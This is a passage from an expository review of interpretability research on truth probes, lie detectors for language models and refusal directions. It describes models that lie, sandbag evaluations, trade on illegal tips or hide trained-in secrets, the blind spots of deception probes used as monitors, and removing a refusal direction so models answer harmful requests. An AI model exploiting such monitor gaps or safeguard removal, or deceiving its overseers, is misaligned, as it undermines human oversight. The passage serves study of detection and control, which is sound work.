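Both effects were larger where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. In the top tenth of questions by confidence, specific directions added about 0.10 and the general one subtracted about 0.11. Steering did very little where the model had favoured the wrong answer. The specific directions helped mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely and raised the probability of the wrong one more.

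This fits the idea that the general direction is only a sum of specific ones, but the test also favoured most of the specific directions. Many of them came from datasets of factual statements, and the test questions were factual too, while the general direction also had to account for sycophancy. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. Separating the effect of generality from the effect of a mismatch between training and test subjects would require the same comparison on several test domains, including some unrelated to facts.

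### Sycophancy in base and chat models

Chat models begin as base models, which only predict text, and become assistants through further training called post-training. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models using probes trained on all five kinds of truth except ethics. The probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model and 0.62 in its chat version, and 0.74 and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter versions. The probe directions for sycophancy and the other kinds of truth were also more similar in the base models.

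They suggest that post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of lying, and that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison makes the first claim plausible for the Llama models. In two Qwen models, the same difference in similarity appeared only when the researchers trained the probes with much stronger regularization, so it depends partly on how the probes are trained. Supporting the second claim would require showing that the change in geometry causes the greater sycophancy, which a comparison of probes can't do.

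Results from the base models offer stronger support for a general truth direction than those from the chat models. The probes were not trained on sycophancy, yet they scored 0.74 on it, well above chance. That is still low for a detector, and Ying and colleagues conclude that detecting sycophantic lies reliably requires examples of them.

### Training on every task but one

In a harder test of joint training, Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of their seven question-answering datasets and tested it on the seventh. The probe performed substantially worse on each held-out dataset than a probe trained on that dataset.

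They then asked whether the missing direction could be put together from the others. They allowed only probes of the form

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

where the θ's on the right are the probes for the other six tasks, and fitted the six weights on labelled examples from the target task. Even with this help, the combined probe did worse than the target's own. Azizian and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the directions are orthogonal.

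It does show that the target's best direction is not a combination of the other six. But that would also be true if all seven tasks shared a direction and each also had its own signals. In the invented example with a general axis, the best combination of six other probes scores 0.81 on a new domain, while the domain's own probe scores 1.00. Scoring below the task's own probe therefore doesn't rule out a shared component. The combination would have to score close to 0.5.

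Low cosine similarity between domains' directions doesn't rule out a shared truth direction either. In the invented example, the directions for two domains have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 despite the shared axis. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied three datasets of factual and hallucinated answers. Within each dataset, the difference in means accounted for most of the signal a probe could detect, but these differences were orthogonal across datasets. Lee and colleagues allow that a detector could still generalize across datasets by weighting several directions differently.

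Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all seven datasets at once and compared it with the sum of the seven separate probes. The two did about equally well, and slightly worse than the task-specific probes. They argue that this confirms the directions are orthogonal, because overlapping directions would have interfered with one another when added. But equal performance does not confirm orthogonality in general, since directions that share a component reinforce each other along it. If the probes use a difference in means and the datasets are balanced and equal in size, the joint direction is exactly the average of the separate ones, whether or not they overlap. The result still matters for reading *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, because it shows on real data that joint training can do well without finding a better direction than the sum of the separate probes.

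Azizian and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, a mixture of 16 small neural networks with a gate that chooses among them for each input. Trained on the same six tasks, it did no better on the seventh than a linear probe, even when they chose its settings using the seventh task's labels. The failure is therefore unlikely to come from restricting the probe to be linear.

They also tried to make the six-task probes safe to use by raising the threshold for calling an answer correct, so that the probes would accept at most 30 percent of wrong answers. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34 percent of wrong answers on average and recognised 52 percent of correct ones. The strictest method accepted 9 percent of wrong answers but recognised only 24 percent of correct ones.

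### Mixtures that helped on new tasks

Liu and colleagues trained on far more material, 41 datasets from 14 tasks. They tested on eight datasets from three other tasks: short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion. Their main model was LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82 percent accurate on new questions from that dataset and 54 percent accurate on the eight test datasets. Training on the 14 tasks raised accuracy on the test datasets to 69 percent, and a difference-in-means probe reached 70 percent. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65 percent. The difference-in-means probe was more accurate in Mistral-7B (77 percent) and LLaMA-2-13B-chat (74 percent).

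Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. One would expect this if the additional tasks cancel out specific signals, as they do in the invented example with a general axis.

The general signal accounts for only part of what a probe can detect. When the training data included examples from the test datasets, logistic regression reached 79 percent accuracy. On XSum, a summarisation dataset, accuracy rose from 64 to 90 percent. Some of this extra accuracy may come from cues in the text, such as signs of machine writing, because Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write false answers for many of the datasets. The same cue could inflate scores on new tasks, since GPT-4 often wrote the false answers in both the training and test tasks.

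Their probe also takes a different input from most of the others. They selected the most informative attention heads across all layers and joined the heads' outputs into one long vector. Probes on the residual stream were at least 3 points less accurate. A "universal hyperplane" in the space of these joined outputs is therefore not a single direction at one layer. They also did not test whether the model uses it.

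Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on three datasets, none of which was the test set, scored much higher than probes trained only on TruthfulQA. The scores below are average AUROCs on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to verify).

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 |
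| GPT-2-Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |

The largest gains they highlight are on SciQ and CommonsenseQA in three of the models, and range from 23 to 42 points (hundredths of AUROC). Llama-3.2-3B gained 24 and 23 points on these two datasets, but its average over all three datasets rose by only 15, which implies that its FEVER score hardly changed or fell slightly.

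The result is most striking for Qwen2-7B, where probes trained without any examples from the test set came close to matching probes trained directly on the three test datasets, which average about 0.93. A sum of unrelated directions would be unlikely to do that. The GPT-2 models barely improved, which could be because they are smaller than the other models or because they are the only ones not trained to follow instructions.

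Cho and colleagues left HaluEval, a fifth dataset, out of these averages. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, although probes trained on HaluEval itself were nearly perfect. The researchers explain that HaluEval's examples have a very different structure. That is a reason to report it separately, but a general direction should also work on examples with a new structure, so the averages probably make joint training look more general than it is.

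Their success came partly from compressing the activations to the five dimensions most closely associated with the labels before fitting the probes. For Qwen2-7B probes trained only on TruthfulQA, this raised transfer from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ and from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA. The training domain was the same with and without compression, so the probe fitted without it had missed a signal in its training data. This directly supports the argument that transfer can fail because of the probe.

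The number of training datasets can't fully explain why mixtures worked here and not for Azizian and colleagues, since three were enough for Cho and colleagues and six were too few for Azizian and colleagues. A more likely reason is that judging supplied answers differs from predicting a model's own mistakes. Liu and colleagues and Cho and colleagues attached correct and incorrect answers to questions, while Azizian and colleagues had the models write the answers. The tasks also differed in difficulty, and Poulis and colleagues found that more reasoning steps make transfer worse even for supplied statements. We can't tell from these studies which difference matters more, because they vary several things at once.

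### Results that would decide between the readings

The most useful experiment would repeat the joint training in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, leaving out one of the ten datasets each time. If the joint probe is a sum of unrelated directions, it should score about 0.5 on the missing dataset no matter how many others it was trained on. If there is a shared direction, the score should rise with the number of training domains, though it may never match that of a probe trained on the missing dataset. Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies would be the most informative datasets to leave out, because single-domain probes fail on them.

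An easier check would be to swap the labels "true" and "false" in half of the training domains and retrain the joint probe. If the probe only sums unrelated directions, its score will stay the same because each direction can change sign, whereas a shared direction would cancel out and lower the score. In the invented example with ten domains, the score on the training domains falls from 0.97 to 0.91. The drop is small even there, so the check needs many domains or a limit on how many dimensions the probe can use. The joint probe did well on the expectation-inverted dataset, which already resembles a domain with swapped labels, and this is a reason to be cautious about calling the probe's direction general truth.

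If a probe succeeded on a domain left out of its training, the result would still need the controls for wording and, ideally, a comparison with an untrained network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes that comparison for DINOv3, an image model, using probes trained on scenes in one visual style and tested on another. The correlation between the probes' predictions and the true properties of the scene was 0.42 higher in the trained network than in the untrained one, almost the same gap as when probes were trained and tested on a single style. For animal positions, directions from the trained network transferred with a correlation of about 0.76, while those from the untrained network had correlations of zero or below.

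Even if a truth direction can be read in every domain, the model might not use it in any of them. Showing that it does would require steering in a domain that wasn't used to find the direction. Cho and colleagues changed Qwen2-7B's error rate on TruthfulQA by 9.1 percentage points with a direction derived from other TruthfulQA questions, while random directions changed it by less than 1 point. They did not test whether such an effect carries over to another dataset.

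## Do lie detectors trained on one kind of deception catch other kinds?

Researchers need examples of lies to train a lie detector for language models. The easiest way to get them is to tell a model to deceive, or give it a character with a reason to, and record its activations. But developers want the detector to catch lies that nobody requested, such as when a model conceals a goal it picked up in training or deliberately does badly on a safety test. The detector is therefore not much use unless it transfers to those lies.

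A deception probe has a different target from a truth probe. A model that sincerely repeats a common error says something false without lying, so a deception probe should respond when the model says something it believes is false, or when it intends to mislead.

### Training on instructions to lie

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the best-known probe of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds it and describes how it is trained. A system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. The researchers then insert the same simple fact as the model's reply in both cases. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe is trained on fragments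 such as "The blue whale is the", which are not yet true or false. They use logistic regression on the model's activations to tell the two instructions apart. Since the replies are identical, any difference in their activations must come from the instruction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on richer scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading bot that can trade on an illegal tip and then has to report to its manager. In another, it deliberately underperforms in an evaluation. AUROCs on such datasets were above 0.96, and the reported detection rate was at least 96 percent at a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of ordinary honest replies. The probe transferred surprisingly well given its plain training data, but it sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and its detection rate was very sensitive to the threshold.

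In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) later found a mistake in how the released code set that threshold. The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all honest replies. The two methods can give very different results when short replies score high. Suppose 98 honest replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two one-token replies score 5. Only 2 of the 9,802 tokens score above 0, so the pooled threshold is 0, and the probe flags 2 percent of honest replies instead of the intended 1 percent. Correcting the calibration lowered detection on the role-playing dataset from 96 to 73.2 percent.

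### A perfect matrix from one template

The transfer matrix in *Rift* has a score of 1.000 in every cell, which looks even better but is much weaker evidence. It rests on only 12 facts in each of three topics. Every lie came from the same role-play prompt, which invites Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A classifier that detected only the invitation would also score 1.000 in every cell, a possibility *Rift* itself raises. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, which is about what one would expect if the prompt's wording were enough to distinguish lies from honest answers.

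*Rift* also tested whether probes trained on role-play lies could detect lies from a bluffing game, and the reverse. To compare activations across models, it represented each one by its cosine similarity to the activations of 48 fixed prompts. The average AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 between families. These lower scores are better evidence of a shared signal than the perfect ones, because the role-play wording can't explain them. Prompt length could still explain some of the transfer between families. In a test that kept the format fixed, padding the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones reduced transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 from 0.96 to nearly 0, though the padding itself also affected Phi-3 unusually strongly.

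### Scores by kind of lie

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to test detectors on lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. It contains replies from four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, across six scenarios that include simply instructing the model to lie. Existing detectors performed close to chance in many settings, especially where the transcript alone isn't enough to identify the lie.

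Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, report scores for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four of the scenarios. They trained a logistic regression probe on data like the benchmark's own training set, plus other lies, and tested it at two depths in the model. The last column shows scores for probes trained on the test scenario itself.

| What the model does | AUROC at 20% depth | AUROC at 66% depth | Trained on the same scenario |
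|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresents itself, on instruction (the "convincing game") | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The last column shows that information about the lie was usually available, but it isn't an exact ceiling, because those probes use activations taken after a follow-up question about deception. Probes that allow interactions between features did no better on average than logistic regression, so the problem isn't just that linear probes are too rigid.

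Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found the same pattern with small neural-network probes trained on instructed lies. With the most data and access to all the layers they sampled, AUROC averaged 0.99 on new instructed lies and 0.67 on three other kinds. Increasing the training set from about 560 to 3,000 transcripts kept improving detection of instructed lies but slightly worsened detection of the other kinds. More examples of one kind of lie can evidently make a probe more specialized in that kind. The probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* had a similar weakness on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

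Noisy labels may explain part of the failure on wrong answers to hazardous questions. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety restrictions check the answers marked as correct for Llama-3.3-70B. The checking model disagreed with the labels of 34 percent of the supposed lies and 13 percent of the honest replies. No detector could score close to 1 on labels that noisy, which fits the ceiling of about 0.8 in the table. Label noise doesn't explain the reversed scores near 0.13 for denials of knowledge.

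### Deception or disobedience?

Natarajan and colleagues tested the Goldowsky-Dill recipe on ten datasets with Gemma-2-9B. AUROC ranged from 0.984 on the convincing game to 0.374 on a dataset where the model is pressured to lie about facts it knows, and was 0.518 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token selections. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance. The choice of facts explained only 2.5 percent, so changing the subject of the training statements, as the matrix in *Rift* does, made little difference here. They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content.

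In one of their examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and it truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX. The standard probe flags the answer as deceptive, which suggests another reading. Perhaps the probe had learned to detect replies that don't fit the model's instructions.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this idea directly. They asked three models questions under 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected the persona's false answer and the ordinary assistant's true one. Any probe that can recognise the persona prompt will separate these. They therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. A third test pits truth against obedience. The model has to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct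 answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, with the true answer counted as the honest one.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories with an incentive to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
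| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first probe did well only when the prompts differed. With a shared prompt, it did worse than chance, and it strongly favored obedient wrong answers over disobedient right ones. But obedience can't fully explain the drop, because the DolusChat probe had the worst score on the obedience test, yet its performance barely fell under a shared persona prompt, where the true answer also goes against the instructions.

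The new probe is trained on simple true and false statements, plus questions that the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. Truth and obedience therefore no longer coincide in the training data, so the perfect score in the last column is expected, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.976 on personas is more informative, since the training data contained no personas. Still, the probe learned to recognise statements the assistant would normally consider false, and they did not test whether that helps detect a model hiding something about itself, as in the gender scenario.

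### When is a false statement a lie?

All these scores depend on the lies being labelled correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet label strategic deception with confidence, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

A model's false answer may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be responding to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. A false answer may also be part of a story. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, in which a Secret Service agent hides a security breach from the President. The model wrote stage directions for the agent's posture and gaze, so it seems to have treated the prompt as a writing exercise. A prompt can also change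 what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different model, it was so hard to persuade otherwise that Smith and colleagues think its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

A detector that flagged none of the three cases might be working correctly and still score badly. A probe could also score well by detecting role play and then miss real deception. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, because the falsehood can harm a user whatever the model "believes" at the time.

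Cooney and colleagues instead tried to build models whose beliefs they could check. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and selected training examples in which the model's written reasoning stated the belief while its answer denied it. The better of the two base models acted on the belief in 78 percent of unfamiliar situations, for example by choosing feminine word endings in a French translation. This is decent evidence that the model held a belief it could lie about.

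They compared these models with *Varied Deception*, their own collection of lies told for many different reasons. Performance here is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
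| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the threshold accounts for some of its collapse. Fine-tuning wasn't the only other cause, because this probe was already at chance when Cooney and colleagues only prompted a model to hide the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 in that test. Apparently the Goldowsky-Dill probe doesn't respond to this kind of secret, while the "Did you lie?" probe does until fine-tuning interferes.

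A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest on trained lies, at 0.82. The comparison favours this model because Cooney and colleagues had selected for lies that are visible in the reasoning. Any such test is similarly circular, since researchers can only prove that a model is lying if they already have some way to detect the lie. The lies that are hardest to detect therefore never get into the test set.

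### Looking for coordinates that transfer

If a probe fails because it relies on details of its training lies, one remedy is to give it fewer details. Mahadik and Skapars had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the directions along which the characters differed most. The first direction cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones. They then trained ordinary probes on each reply's position along the top three directions instead of its full activation.

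Transfer improved for most pairs among five deception datasets. The biggest gains came where the ordinary probe had done badly, and a few pairs that already worked well got worse. Some probes lost accuracy on their own dataset, as expected after discarding dataset-specific signals. Results were broadly similar on an 8-billion-parameter model. The evidence is thin because the test sets had only 40 to 201 replies and no larger models were tested, but it fits the idea that ordinary probes miss a shared signal.

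Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, take the directions from the training activations. A language model then rates each direction on whether the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring examples resembles a general form of deception. Probes limited to the best-rated directions closed 78 percent of the gap between an ordinary probe and a reference probe on insider trading, but only 25 percent on sandbagging.

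Broader training data has not reliably improved lie detectors. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe with more varied instructions, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose for some models and fell for others.

### Monitors with known blind spots

A monitor can be useful without catching every kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it. On each of their ten datasets, at least one probe with instructions aimed at a specific type of deception beat the standard probe. The average AUROC was 0.689 for the standard probe, 0.721 for the best single probe, and 0.797 when they picked the best targeted probe for each dataset.

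The 0.797 figure is optimistic because it comes from choosing probes by their test results. In a fairer check, a probe chosen on half of a dataset ranked first on the other half 45 percent of the time, against 6 percent by chance. On 12 of 16 artificial datasets, each built around one type of deception, the probe meant for that type beat the standard probe. Matching a probe to a known threat therefore helps fairly often, but not reliably.

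Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that a lie detector could serve as one of several auditing tools, and might even respond to misbehaviour in general. They call this the "weak hope". The "strong hope" is to use a detector to establish with high confidence what a model believes, which they consider well out of reach.

When lies are rare, most of the replies a probe flags can be honest, so flagged replies need a second check. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a probe catches 73 percent of lies with 1 percent false alarms. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 73 lies and 999 honest replies, so about 7 percent of its flags are correct. The probe is still accurate enough to select replies for a slower, more expensive monitor to read.

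A probe must also improve on a monitor that reads only the text. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), Avi Parrack and colleagues found that access to activations gave only a weak advantage and that the probes often flag fiction and role play. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, access to the hidden layer closest to the output added an average of 0.13 to the AUROC on instructed lies of the kind the probe was trained on. But on wrong answers to hazardous questions, adding hidden layers made detection slightly worse than using the text and its probabilities alone.

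Relying on known blind spots assumes that testing has found the important ones. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for confounds, including the one for obedience, but scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona prompt. For strategic deception, researchers lack reliable examples on which to look for blind spots. Smith and colleagues accept that probes trained on simple lies might generalize to strategic deception, but they object that nobody can currently check, and a developer would want evidence that the probes generalize before halting a deployment because one had fired.

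## Is refusal one direction across reasons and languages?

Refusal is easier to study than lying because a reader can usually tell from a reply whether the model refused. Researchers can therefore add a direction to a model's activations and count how many more requests it refuses. Most of the evidence on refusal comes from such interventions, not from the transfer scores of probes.

### The 2024 claim and its prompts

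Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful instructions from safety test sets and on 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction controls refusal in each model.

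The result holds across five model families, which is good evidence that it generalizes across models. But every refused prompt in the concept set was harmful, so the result is no evidence about other reasons for refusing. Models also decline requests that they can't carry out, that lack necessary information, or that merely sound dangerous.

Since harm and refusal almost always coincided in these prompts, the difference in means could just as well be a direction for harm. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" may represent "harm" or "danger". The yoga reply fits that reading, since the model both refused and described a harmless activity as dangerous. Later work supports distinguishing harm from refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction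 and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a manipulated prompt had stopped it from refusing.

### Eleven sets of refused requests

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, derived a separate direction from each of 11 sets of prompts. Each direction is the difference in means between 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. Six sets cover safety and content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover inability, such as requests that treat the model as a person with a body. Two cover missing or unknowable information, and the last is meant to cover mistaken refusals.

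In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It ranged from 0.92, between hate speech and crime, to −0.06, between incomplete requests and the supposed mistaken refusals. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because when Joad and colleagues drew new samples of 32 prompts from the same set, the resulting directions had an average cosine of at least 0.95.

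A cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence that two directions have much in common, because ten of the 11 sets share the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the average activations of two refused sets and of the harmless pool form an equilateral triangle, so that each group differs equally from the other two. Both directions then start at the harmless corner and form an angle of 60 degrees, whose cosine is exactly 0.5. The typical values are therefore about what we would expect if the refused sets shared nothing except being different from the harmless prompts.

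The eleventh set, from XSTest, gives a cleaner comparison because it has its own harmless prompts. XSTest pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as "How can I annihilate the bed bugs in my house?" The direction from this set had cosines of 0.39 to 0.72 with the six safety directions and only −0.06 to 0.24 with the other four. The safety directions evidently share something, but the cosines are little evidence that refusals for inability or missing information share it.

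This set probably doesn't represent mistaken refusals, though. Joad and colleagues used XSTest's unsafe prompts as the refused side, according to an appendix, so the direction separates real danger from apparent danger. In another test, they compared harmless prompts that a model had refused with harmless ones it had answered. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the usual direction, which contrasts refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. The cosine was 0.39 when the answered harmless prompts in the usual direction came from XSTest. If the usual direction represented refusal in general, mistaken refusals should also lie along it. Joad and colleagues conclude that it is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

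### Adding any of the directions

They then added each direction while the model answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, Gemma refused roughly 90 percent or more of both groups, whichever direction they used. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, except with the direction for incomplete requests. With that direction, Llama refused only 65 percent of harmful and 70 percent of harmless prompts. Qwen refused 50 and 47 percent, about what the test set was designed to produce with no steering.

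Agreement at the strongest setting is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the effects of any two directions can't differ much once a model refuses nearly everything. At moderate strengths, the effects differ. In Gemma, the directions for inability and missing information had to be applied much more strongly than the safety directions to produce a similar refusal rate. The table compares settings at which Gemma refused about two thirds of the harmless prompts.

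| Direction from requests that | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask for help with crimes | 30 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| ask for hate speech | 30 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| treat the model as a person | 60 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| need abilities the model lacks | 60 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

At twice the strength, the two inability directions have almost the same effect as the two safety directions. This supports Joad and colleagues' description of a single control knob better than the full-strength results do, but refusals of harmful prompts are again close to their maximum, so they have little room to differ.

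Whether the refusal direction generalizes across reasons therefore depends on whether it is used to distinguish refused from answered requests or to cause refusal. No single direction separates refused from answered requests in every set. But adding a direction derived from one set usually makes the model refuse other kinds of requests too, and the increase in refused harmless requests is similar whichever set the direction comes from.

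These two results are compatible. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but adding either one raises the first coordinate by the same amount. If the model refuses when the first coordinate is high enough, both directions raise the refusal rate equally. The second coordinate could affect something else, such as the wording of the refusal.

Removing directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, the models no longer made most of their safety refusals, but they still refused many of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Evidently, some of those refusals don't depend on the safety direction.

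Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for the shared part. For each set, they ranked the 16,384 features of a Gemma dictionary by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. They describe these as a reusable core, with a tail of other features specific to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers.

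The core may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. A similar dictionary for the same model has only about 90 features active at a time, so a list of 1,000 may well include many that hardly distinguish the two groups. Features that never activate would tie at zero and could fill the end of every list in the same order. Steering provides better evidence. Steering with the average direction of just the top ten features in each set also made Gemma and Llama refuse more, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

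A shared feature can also mean different things on different prompts. Joad and colleagues had a language model label features from the prompts that activated them most. One feature was labeled "Malware and doxxing requests" on the crime prompts and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" on prompts that need abilities the model lacks.

### How the model refuses

The directions differ more clearly in the kind of refusal they produce. Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. When they added the direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma replied that it was an AI assistant and not capable of stealing. When they added the direction derived from incomplete requests, it replied that it couldn't understand the question.

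A language model classified 25 refusals per direction. In Gemma, every refusal produced by the two inability directions cited the model's limitations, and 76 percent of those produced by the direction from incomplete requests cited an unclear question. Elsewhere, the reasons given matched the direction's source less closely. With the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, Llama and Qwen most often refused on safety grounds, in 48 and 64 percent of refusals respectively.

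Different reasons for refusing tend to come with different topics, so the directions might reflect the topic rather than the reason. To check this, Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts used to find a direction, keeping their subject but inviting another kind of refusal. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites from other reasons to safety raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two others had no clear effect. The reason for refusing therefore matters separately from the topic, but most of the evidence comes from one of the six rewrites.

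*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) held the decision to refuse nearly constant and measured the wording. Gemma-2-9B was asked questions it already declines to answer, such as "What is your exact system prompt?" It usually declines these by talking about itself as a language model. Adding the difference in mean activations between harmful and ordinary prompts raised the rate of words and phrases about harm and safety from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, and the model still refused more than 80 percent of the time. Adding random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16.

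The median reply went from about 1 to about 11, so the increase doesn't come from a few unusual replies. Part of the increase is a shift towards stock phrases, because the word list includes "I cannot provide". Ten prompts per category is very few for deriving a direction in 3,584 dimensions. But a smaller Gemma model showed the same effect, with a rise from 1.72 to 6.37.

The reverse experiment worked much less well. Adding the direction from questions about the model itself to harmful requests raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that the harm direction encodes both the category of the request and the vocabulary of the refusal, while the direction from questions about the model encodes mainly the category. The model refused both before and after the change, so counting only refusals would not have revealed the effect.

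### Several directions for the same reason

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several refusal directions even when all the refused requests were harmful, so a model doesn't necessarily have just one direction per reason. The researchers used optimisation, rather than averaging activations, to search for directions that control refusal while leaving the model's replies to harmless requests mostly intact.

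They extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with all λ's at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the b's are perpendicular directions. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions they sampled generally controlled refusal. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

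A cone alone doesn't show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two coordinates is high enough. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or any positive mixture of them raises the sum, so an experiment that only added directions would find a two-dimensional cone, even though refusal depends on a single quantity. Adding the 11 directions from Joad and colleagues' sets has the same limitation, because any direction that raises the relevant quantity will cause refusals if enough of it is added.

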